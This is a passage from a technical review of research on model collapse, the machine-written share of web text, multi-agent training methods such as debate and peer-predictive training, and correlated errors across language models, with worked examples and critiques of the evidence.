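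Averages can also hide collapse. In the bell-curve example with replaced data, the variance averaged across chains can stay constant while it shrinks in most of them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer trains only one chain and should therefore care about the typical chain. It counts a method as collapsing if the probability that the model ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth approaches 1. The bell-curve example collapses by this definition.

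### How much new human text is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof assumes that each model's outputs are an unbiased sample of what it has learned. Developers often sample differently, using a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even more likely. This adds an error in the same direction at every generation, so the errors don't cancel out the way independent errors partly do.

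*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with a fixed list of possible outputs, in which each round adds new human and machine items to everything collected so far. Earlier research by Marchi and others showed that with no new human items, such a system eventually produces either a few outputs over and over or all outputs equally often. Keeping the original data does not prevent this, because its share of the total approaches zero while the bias that causes the problem continues.

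Suppose people give answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B the other 40 per cent. A model that has learned these proportions and samples at a temperature of 0.5 writes A about 69 per cent of the time (0.36/0.52). If developers add only its output and that of its successors, Marchi and colleagues' equations imply that A will make up about 89 per cent of the collection by the time it has grown tenfold. If they add as many human items as machine items, A settles at 75 per cent, the average of the model's 90 per cent and people's 60 per cent. With nine human items for every machine item, A settles at about 61 per cent. New human data stop the drift at either ratio, but a larger share of human data keeps the collection closer to what people write.

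Marchi and colleagues also calculate how much human data is enough to guarantee that such a system stabilizes. Earlier work measured the difference between two sets of probabilities by Euclidean distance, which is misleadingly small when there are many possible outputs. For example, two models that spread their output evenly over separate halves of a list of 10,000 items never produce the same item, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. They instead use the Fisher-Rao distance, which gives such a pair the same large value however long the list is. The resulting guarantee requires much more human data.

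This is only a sufficient condition, and a very cautious one. In the example with two answers, it requires about 25 human items per machine item, although one to one is enough to stop the drift. With 50,000 equally likely outputs and a temperature of 1, it requires at least 5 billion to one, although sampling at that temperature adds no bias. Marchi and colleagues ran no experiments. They make a good case that new human data are valuable, but their ratio does not estimate how much developers need.

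Developers may not need new human data in every model's training set. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the models that produced that data learn only from stable sources.

### How much of the web machines write

The best-known measurements of how many new web articles are machine-written come from Graphite, a search-marketing firm. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026, through three programs that detect machine-written text. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35.9 per cent of new articles were mainly machine-written. The share reached 48 per cent within two years of the release and has stayed at around half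 since early 2025.

An earlier version of the study used one detector, Surfer, and counted an article as machine-written if Surfer attributed no more than half of it to a person, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite tested Surfer on 15,894 articles published before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and it misclassified 4.2 per cent of them as machine-written. Graphite also had GPT-4o write 6,009 articles, and Surfer misclassified 0.6 per cent of these as human-written, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. The newer study uses three detectors, each with an average error rate below 2 per cent, according to GPTZero, which sells one of them. Using three detectors lowered the estimated share of machine-written articles by 3.3 percentage points.

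Errors of this size can't explain a share of one half. With Surfer's error rates, a true share of 50 per cent would appear as about 52. But the error rates may be higher on the web than in the tests. Detectors that recognize articles straight from GPT-4o may miss text from newer models or text that a person has edited. Many articles are also now partly human and partly machine-written, so any single percentage depends on how much machine-written text an article must contain to be counted.

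Pew Research Center also found a steady rise in machine-written text when it ran two versions of a detector on web crawls from different years. The less accurate version flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT as machine-written, so its figures for 2021 and 2022 mostly reflect false positives.

The Graphite figure is the machine-written share of new English articles and lists, not of training data. It excludes forums, program code, books and everything else developers train on, and it counts articles rather than words. Machines could write half of new articles and still account for a much smaller share of all the text on the web, most of which predates 2022. If the web had grown by the same amount each year for 15 years, and machines had written half of what was added in the last three, they would have written a tenth of the total.

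Sampling from Common Crawl adds another bias. Futurism's *Flood Watch* notes, citing Axios, that many sites with paywalls block Common Crawl, so the sample misses articles that people almost certainly wrote. The figure may therefore overstate the share of machine writing in new articles generally. This bias matters less for estimating what developers get from Common Crawl, because they don't get those articles either.

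### Which case the web resembles

The web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Unlike in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, people also keep adding new text, which should help. If Graphite's figure held for all new text, developers would receive about one human item for each machine item. In the example with two answers, that ratio let A rise from 60 to 75 per cent before it levelled off. The real effect could be smaller, since many models write the web's text at different settings, people choose what to publish, and developers filter what they collect. Kazdan and colleagues consider collapse unlikely for these reasons.

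Filtering may be able to remove much of the machine-written text. GPTZero reports that a separate study by Graphite found that machine-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Developers don't use Google's rankings to choose training text, so this shows only that some selection methods leave out most of these articles.

Text from before 2022 doesn't cover later events, so developers who want current knowledge need newer pages, a growing share of which is machine-written. They also have to recognize human text to add it in a chosen ratio. This is a difficulty for any plan that depends on a steady supply of new human text. Myakala and colleagues raise it against accumulation in general, which goes too far, because a developer can keep everything without knowing who wrote it. In their small test of screening, a simple threshold flagged human text four times as often as intended,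 though better calibration fixed most of this. Removing more text than was contaminated also risked losing useful human writing.

The most direct evidence would come from training identical models on equal amounts of text from older and newer crawls. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an open collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, makes this comparison practical. Its 2024 release predates the period when about half of new articles were machine-written, so a current test would also need later snapshots.

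Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. Models trained on newer crawls might be worse because publishers have blocked the crawler, not because machines write more of the remaining pages. They might be better because the newer pages cover recent events that appear in the tests. A fairer comparison would use pages from the same month and the same kinds of site, training one model on a normal sample and another on an equally large sample from which detectors had removed machine-written pages. The tests would have to score rare names and subjects separately, because a loss there could leave the average unchanged. Researchers could measure slow drift only by repeating the comparison on new crawls for several years.

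## Whether training several models on their exchanges does better than training one

Keeping old text can stop a series of models from getting much worse, but it doesn't make each model better than the last. People who favour multi-agent training expect exchanges between models to bring that improvement. Testing this requires comparing models trained on their exchanges with a single model trained on its own output. Researchers have run several such experiments since the start of 2025, mostly with small models.

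### Copies that learn different roles

In the society-of-thought study, one model wrote every part of the dialogues. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead trained six copies of one language model separately. Three were generators, which write first answers, and three were critics, which revise them. Each round of training had five steps.

1. Each generator answers a problem on its own.
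2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer.
3. The most common revised answer becomes the reference. Nobody checks whether it is right.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own answers that agree with the reference.
5. Each critic trains on exchanges that ended with the reference answer. Some began with a different answer, so the critic practises correcting mistakes. Others began with the same one, so it practises keeping a good answer.

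The trained copies then debate the problems again, which produces the data for the next round.

No generator trains on another generator's answers, so small differences between them can grow. Subramaniam and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation about a model that trains only on the questions it gets right. If the model starts by answering 34 per cent of questions correctly in one topic and 33 per cent in each of two others, it trains slightly more on the first topic and improves more there. By their equations, after 15 rounds it answers 55 per cent correctly in that topic and 22 per cent in each of the others. Another copy may specialize in a different topic, which keeps the group varied. The equations hold each model's total skill constant, so they explain why the copies differ but not why the group improves.

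The researchers tested the method on arithmetic, school mathematics and the three easiest of the five levels of MATH. For each task, they trained on 500 problems and tested on 500 others. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems answered correctly after one round of training.

| Model | One untrained model | Debate, untrained copies | Debate, copies of one trained model | Debate, separately trained copies |
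|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 (4 billion) | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two columns, where separate training added between 2 and 5 points over training one model and letting copies of it debate. The standard errors are about 2 points, so no single difference is conclusive, but separate training also did better in all eight comparisons on the other two tasks. Much of the total gain came without any training, from letting copies of a model debate while answering. This supplied more than half of the gain for GPT-3.5 and Phi-3.

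Further rounds widened the difference. Between the first and fifth rounds, the score rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent for the Phi-3 group and from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent for the Mistral group. When the researchers trained a single model repeatedly, its performance peaked after the first round and then declined. Its answers also became much more alike, while the separately trained copies' answers stayed varied. Sampling the single model's answers at a higher temperature did not make up the difference. Giving untrained copies of Llama 3 different labels and role descriptions did not either, and they scored 50.8 per cent, slightly below ordinary debate.

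This is the best evidence that training several models can keep improving results after training one no longer does. But the scores are for the group, which needs several models to answer each question. Subramaniam and colleagues do not report how well each trained copy answers alone, so it is unclear whether any one model learned much from the exchanges. They acknowledge that the method is substantially more expensive to train and use, and suggest distilling the debate into a single model, but they didn't try this.

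They also did not test separately trained copies that never saw one another's answers. The experiments on ensembles showed that averaging the predictions of separately trained models can help even if the models have never interacted, so some of the gain could come from having several sets of weights rather than from the exchange.

### Different models that share a reference answer

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different developers can improve one another. They trained Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, then measured each model's accuracy on its own.

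The models answer a question one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. The last model's answer becomes the reference because that model has seen all the other answers. The order changes with each pass through the questions, so each model has a chance to go last.

Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with an update whose size depends on pointwise mutual information. This measures how much one piece of text raises the log-probability of another. Here it is

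r = log p(reference | question, own answer) − log p(reference | question)

and the weight of the update is

w = 1/(1 + e^(r/3))

If a model's own answer makes the reference 20 times as probable, r is about 3 and the weight is 0.27. The weight is 0.5 if the answer makes no difference, and 0.73 if it makes the reference one-twentieth as probable. Models that already agree with the reference therefore change less.

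Feng and colleagues say that the larger updates push a dissenting model towards the group's answer, but the formulas don't obviously have this effect. A dissenting model trains on its own answer, so a larger update makes it more likely to repeat that answer. Only the last model trains on the reference. The method may work for another reason, for example because each model trains on answers it wrote after reading the others' work.

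The table compares training the models on their exchanges with training each model separately, either on its own answers or on an answer that agrees with a majority vote. It gives the average accuracy of the three models, in per cent.

| Test | Before training | Own answers | Majority answers | Peer-predictive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
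| MATH, whole-number answers | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Peer-predictive training did best for every model on every test, though the gains were small, between 2.2 and 4.3 points. The other methods barely helped, so extra training on machine-written answers does not explain the result. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters together, and both improved. The stronger model's gain is hard to explain as distillation from a better teacher.

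However, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the results do not show how much they would improve on new questions. The researchers leave that for future work. Their comparison with conventional training is also less informative, because the conventionally trained models never saw the test questions. The researchers trained these single models on 500 problems with known answers from another collection, using the same number of updates, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Equal numbers of updates also don't mean equal computation, because peer-predictive training needs several models to write and score answers before each update.

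Feng and colleagues report that the gains level off over five passes. Some scores peaked before the last pass. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic word problems, for example, fell from 60.1 per cent after the fourth pass to 58.7 after the fifth. Qwen's accuracy on simultaneous equations was still rising, from 24.6 to 25.5 per cent. The researchers had set the size of the training steps to shrink towards zero by the end of the fifth pass, so progress would probably have slowed anyway.

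Their theory is more optimistic than these results. It describes each model's skill, s, and the quality of the shared reference, v, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whenever the reference is better than the model, the two change over time according to

ds/dt = a(1 − s)(v − s) and dv/dt = b(1 − v)m

where m is the skill of the best model and a and b are positive constants. Feng and colleagues prove that any model below the reference's final level eventually reaches that level. But if the best model has any skill at all, the second equation keeps raising v until it reaches 1, so every model eventually becomes perfect. The equations assume that the shared reference keeps improving without outside help, which is the main point in dispute.

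### Models that set their own problems

The experiments so far used fixed collections of problems, but in self-play a model can also produce the problems. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, treat a model's ability as its performance in a competitive game against itself. They report that self-play alone made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct better at following instructions, and improved it more than methods that used additional data. "Data-free" describes only the self-play stage, since the model had already learned from human text in pretraining.

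In R-Zero, another 2025 system, a challenger writes problems and a solver attempts them, with no outside answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps this loop but gives the challenger a few human-written examples. It also selects problems of medium difficulty, judged by how often the solver succeeds.

Without outside answers, a system often uses the solver's most frequent answer as the label for each new problem. These labels are least reliable on hard problems, where the solver has the most to learn. If only four answers in ten agree, for example, those four may all make the same mistake.

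In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35.06 per cent over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The system was writing harder problems, so the solver had not necessarily become worse. The system's own method, which looks for logical discrepancies in its answers, produced more accurate labels throughout, but their accuracy also declined.

Label accuracy rose steadily over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), even though the system selected harder problems each time. The system used known answers for some problems and chose all of them from an existing collection, so the difficulty could not rise without limit as it can when a challenger writes the problems. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the improvement lasts.

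A lack of new problems can cause a plateau. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a system on unlabelled geospatial questions. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent after the first round to 71.3 after the sixth, when it was levelling off. Accuracy kept rising when the researchers doubled the pool of questions at each stage, so they concluded that limited data had caused the earlier plateau. This is encouraging for self-improvement, but the extra questions came from an existing dataset rather than from the system.

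Newer systems also change how they judge answers. *J-Zero* (2026), for instance, trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver. A trained judge could be more reliable than a majority vote, but it could also learn to make the same mistakes as the solver. Self-play with verified answers avoids this problem but needs a verifier.

Games also avoid this problem, because the rules determine who won. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models in multi-turn zero-sum games, and claims that this encourages reasoning. Improvement on mathematics would be notable because the games contain no mathematical solutions to memorize. But it wouldn't show that the opponent needs to keep improving, since playing a fixed opponent also gives practice at planning and checking. Comparing self-play with play against a fixed opponent, over the same number of games, would show how much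 self-play adds.

### Debate, voting and extra computation

A debate produces many answers, and choosing the most common one is often better than relying on a single answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that this explains most of the gain from debate. They did not train any models, but their result matters for training because *Multiagent Finetuning* takes its training data from debates.

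In their theory, each agent's belief works like a count of votes. Suppose each of five agents begins with six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. In one round of debate, each agent hears all five answers, including its own, and adds one vote for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the agent's new probability of being right is, on average,

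(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6

Some debates raise this probability and others lower it, but the average stays at 60 per cent however many rounds the agents debate. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Voting does help. If the five agents answer independently, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, and with 25 agents it is right about 85 per cent. If the five vote after one round of debate, the majority is right about 67.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than without debate, because the agents have all heard the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistake.

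The theory assumes that agents count opinions and ignore the quality of arguments. A correct proof then has no more influence than a confident mistake. If models can recognize a good argument, debate should raise their average accuracy.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote, using five agents on seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one agent averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 and the vote 76.9. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. Debate did worse than the vote even though the vote used five answers per question and the shortest debates used 15.

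Almost all of voting's lead with Qwen came from simple arithmetic. On the other six sets of questions, voting and the best form of debate were about equal. Debate did better on questions in professional medicine, particularly when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, where it scored 84.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 for voting.

In another test, the researchers fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. The average score with Qwen rose to about 83 per cent. A group couldn't reach this score by itself, because the method requires someone to know the right answer and gives each agent several chances to find it. But the result suggests that groups often produce the right answer and then abandon it.

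Subramaniam and colleagues found a larger benefit from debate. On MATH, debate between untrained copies beat voting by 1.4 to 6.2 points. But their vote used only three answers, while the debate used six and several summaries. Three answers to a hard problem may all differ, and then the vote is no better than picking one at random. A vote among six or more would have been a fairer comparison.

A group can also train on voted answers without any debate. When Subramaniam and colleagues trained one model this way, its accuracy with voting rose by 1.4 to 5.0 points on MATH. Training separate generators and critics raised the accuracy of debate by 4.3 to 5.8 points. This is some evidence that specialized training helps more than training on voted answers, although it also used more computation.

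A vote among models can be a poor training target, especially when the models differ greatly in ability. Before the peer-predictive training, Qwen alone answered 32.6 per cent of the MATH questions correctly, but a vote among the three models was right on only 25.8 per cent.

Generating more answers per question can also raise scores far more than these forms of training. Feng and colleagues report that the untrained Llama model scored 24.4 per cent on the MATH questions with one answer per question, and 62.0 per cent with 16. Training added only about 2 points to each figure. The gain from using 16 answers is surprisingly large if the most common answer was the one scored, so the higher score may instead count every question for which at least one of the 16 answers was right.

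### An economy of agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard and elsewhere, organizes agents through a market in which they bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step and collects any reward from the task. Suppose a planner bids 2, and an executor then bids 3 and finishes the task for a reward of 5. The planner pays 2 and receives the executor's 3, so it gains 1, and the executor gains 2. The planner earns money even though it didn't finish the task, because it left the work in a state that another agent would pay to take over.

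Agents also pay a regular rent. Those that run out of money disappear, while successful ones produce modified copies of themselves. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors, so the system tries it at least once.

All the agents use the same language model with frozen weights, and differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. Qi and colleagues recognize that freezing the weights may prevent the agents from gaining new skills, and suggest training the weights in future work.

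In their main result, a group of agents built on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent on MATH, compared with 51.9 for a single agent. The starting score is low partly because each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time. The 57.0 per cent comes from the best run, and the average across runs was 43.9 per cent, well below the single agent's published score. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, gives the 57 per cent without the average.

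Results on other tasks are more favourable. On questions about company finances, the group averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 for a single agent with access to all the tools. The group's average fell to 26.0 when no new agents were created from failed ones. On a task of reducing the cost of moving data between computers, the group's average cost was 673, compared with 930 for a system that improves programs with a single agent. How the agents are organized can therefore matter a great deal, and adding more of them isn't enough. But the rewards came from the tasks themselves, so the agents had outside information about what worked.

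These comparisons do not control for the amount of computation used. According to John, the team plans to compare three uses of the same computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model more computation per problem, and dividing the work among many agents.

### What a fair comparison would require

The training experiments described here used either open models with at most 8 billion parameters or GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. They ran for at most six rounds or passes. None compared interacting models with a single model at equal total computation, so they can't show whether exchanges would be a good use of a large developer's budget.

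A developer could test this by starting from one of the most capable models and training it in three ways. In the first, one model would sample as many answers to each problem as the computing budget allowed and train on the most common one. In the second, several copies would each do the same without seeing one another's work. In the third, the copies would debate and train as generators and critics. Each method would get the same total computation, including that used to write answers, and the same new problems in every round. No model would receive the correct answers during training.

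The training should continue for at least ten rounds, because the single model in *Multiagent Finetuning* fell behind mainly in the later rounds. After each round, the developer would distil each group into one model and test that model on unseen problems, so that no method benefited from using more models to answer. The problems would have to be much harder than those in MATH, or the strongest models would have little room to improve.

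If the debating copies produced a better model than the separate copies, the exchange would explain the difference. If the two groups did equally well and both beat the single model, the benefit would come from having several sets of weights. If the single model did just as well, developers could get the same improvement by sampling more answers from it.

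## Whether the models differ enough to teach one another

Suppose three models each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time. If they give identical answers to half the questions and independent answers to the rest, the vote is right 74.2 per cent of the time.

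The same arithmetic applies to teaching. Suppose one of the independent models adopts the other two's answer whenever they agree. It corrects a mistake on 14.7 per cent of questions (0.3 × 0.7²) and picks up a new one on 6.3 per cent (0.7 × 0.3²), a net gain of 8.4 points. If all three make the same mistakes, it gains nothing. Singer and Garzino Demo's case for diverse teams therefore depends on how much real models' mistakes differ.

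### How often models make the same mistake

When a question has several wrong answers, two mistaken models can outvote a correct one only if they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often mistaken models do so. They used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

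When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. The models' errors were also correlated in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

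Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. According to the researchers' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60 per cent of their wrong answers, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate share about 74 per cent. This makes it less likely that the best models can improve by teaching one another. But the questions may explain part of the pattern, because strong models make few mistakes, and some of those may be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

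Different language models can make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions, and found that all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one of these, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more questions.

Comparing models' shared errors with random choice exaggerates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers attract almost every model. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models (703 pairs) answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two mistaken models would choose the same answer to each question. They scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 matches this estimate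 and 1 is the maximum. The average was around 0.14, so models shared more errors than the estimate predicted, but the excess was much smaller than the comparison with random choice suggests.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would make different mistakes. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them in two ways. One was similarity of meaning, which did not help. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning had an average shared-error score of 0.139, and pairs whose answers differed least had 0.141.

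The other comparison used a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of one text, C(y) that of another and C(xy) that of the two joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. The distance between them is 0.67 if they compress to 180 bytes together, and 0.25 if they share many phrases and compress to 130 bytes together. The researchers then scrambled the texts to estimate how much of this distance came merely from their mix of characters, and removed that part. The remaining distance did predict shared errors. The score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

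The relationship is fairly weak. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the correlation averaged −0.22 and was statistically clear on only four of the ten benchmarks. But it suggests that a developer who picks partner models for their different opinions may not get models that make different mistakes.

### How alike open-ended answers are

For the many questions that have no single right answer, researchers measure how similar the models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They used an embedding model to convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and scored the similarity of two answers on a scale where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction.

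The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from a single model were usually closer, averaging above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

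These scores seem high because unrelated texts score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is the wrong comparison, since any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from 43 of the original study's models, they found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study were therefore about as close as answers expressing different ideas on the same subject.

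Some excess similarity remained. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the pairs Jiang and colleagues reported. But the 61 per cent figure is for pairs of answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another.

The similarity of the metaphors is harder to dismiss. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 750 new ones from 15 more recent models, and 80.5 per cent used a river, against 90.2 per cent in the original responses. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so when given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that models had written most of them.

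### What happens when models share a pool of text

Models that differ can become more alike by learning from one another. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The models shared a pool of text that began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added a sentence about Bitcoin's prospects.

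After 60 rounds, the pool held 200 sentences, 90 per cent of them machine-written. The overall distance between the models' average answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5, and their sentences had become nearly identical in meaning. However, the models' weights never changed. They were answering one question after reading much of the same material, so their growing agreement is not surprising.

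Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse networks whose members do retrain on one another's output. Each model also has its own supply of real data. A simple case of their training rule shows what happens. Suppose each model learns a single number, the average of its training data. Then

m = (r + λp)/(1 + λ)

where r is the average of the model's own real data, p is the average of the shared pool and λ is the weight of pool data relative to real data. Let one model's real data average 0 and the other's 10, and let both contribute equally to the pool. With λ = 1, the models settle at 2.5 and 7.5, half as far apart as their real data. With λ = 9, they settle at 4.5 and 5.5. If each learns only from the other instead of from the pool, λ = 1 leaves them 3.3 apart, so it also matters who learns from whom.

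Becoming more alike can make models more or less accurate. If the true value is 5 and each model had learned an error from its own data, the exchange has corrected both. If the two models were describing different things, such as medical practice in different countries, the exchange has made both less accurate. Either way, they have less left to teach each other unless they keep receiving separate data. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that exchange lowers an upper limit on the differences between models. Their experiments used artificial data points and small images, so the effect could be different in language models.

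### Whether more models slow the loss

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether it is better to train one model on all the available text or several models on separate parts of it. They started with copies of OPT-125m, the model that Shumailov and colleagues had used, and divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies. After training, each copy wrote continuations of its share of the text. The researchers shuffled all the continuations together, divided them equally among the copies for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds. The total amount of text was the same regardless of the number of models.

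The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the human text, but its perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text then rose quickly. The 16 models started out worse, since each had learned from only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over the rounds. Four models had the lowest perplexity averaged over all ten rounds. The single model had the lowest average only over the first three rounds or fewer, or the first two or fewer with GPT-2, a model of about the same size. When the models had 350 million parameters, the single model deteriorated faster, and 16 models did best over ten rounds.

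These results favour having several models, but they don't isolate the benefit of differences between them. A model that shares the text with 15 others also trains on a sixteenth as much machine-written text in each round, so it sees fewer bad examples. Hodel and West acknowledge that this becomes an advantage once the text is poor enough, though their follow-up tests suggest that it doesn't explain the whole result. They also measure a group's diversity by the number of models in it, which would not change even if the models became nearly identical.

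Human text reduced the advantage of larger groups. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the machine-written text with original Wikipedia text in every round, the single model benefited most. The best number of models still rose over the rounds, much as it did without the Wikipedia text. The researchers didn't test full accumulation, which might reduce the advantage further.

### Collapse as cultural evolution

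Languages also change as they pass from learner to learner, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies linguists' research on this to language models. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the previous learner's output and then produces examples for the next. The language drifts towards whatever the learners find easiest. In experiments with people, it stays expressive only if they also have to use it to communicate.

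Guo and colleagues ran chains of ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Changes could therefore pass down the chain only through the text.

The chain lost rare constructions first. With Llama 2, the rarest quarter of 50 English sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original variety (measured as entropy), while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, and basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. Irregular verb forms became 43 per cent less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth, which is similar to the order in which people regularize language.

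The language became more regular at first, then less so. Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificial text that was already highly regular, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33.

Chains that began with very different text therefore ended up with almost the same score. This suggests that if all the models in a group have the same built-in preferences, giving them different text at the start may not keep them different for long. This evidence is only indirect, because each chain had one learner per generation and no new human text.

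Selection prevented most of the decline. When a larger Llama model kept the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests of meaning and consistency, the score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. Keeping a random 70 per cent gave 0.33, about the same as no selection. Guo and colleagues compare the selecting model to a listener who needs to understand the speaker. The model only graded passages and did not ask questions or reply, so the experiment is stronger evidence for selection than for conversation.

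### Where useful differences could come from

Separate training data is the source of difference between models with the best experimental support, mainly from Hodel and West. They also report that a single model can lose even its early advantage over a group when the group combines different model families. Commercial models probably share more training data than the models in that experiment, because their developers collect much of the same web and sometimes use the same published datasets. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or text from other models as possible reasons for the similarity they found, but did not test either explanation.

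Training copies for different roles also kept them varied in *Multiagent Finetuning*. Merely giving untrained copies different role descriptions did not help.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking the model to be a poet who avoids clichés greatly increased the variety of its metaphors, as measured by embeddings. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could have been due to chance. Personas may help with creative writing, but they don't necessarily make errors independent. A model can give the same wrong date for a battle whether it plays a cautious historian or a bold one, because both personas draw on the same weights.

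Tools could make models' errors more independent because they bring in information that the weights lack. Two copies of a model that search different medical databases may find different evidence. If they use the same search engine, they may repeat the same unreliable page. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools. They propose comparing complete systems, including their tools and memory, in future work.

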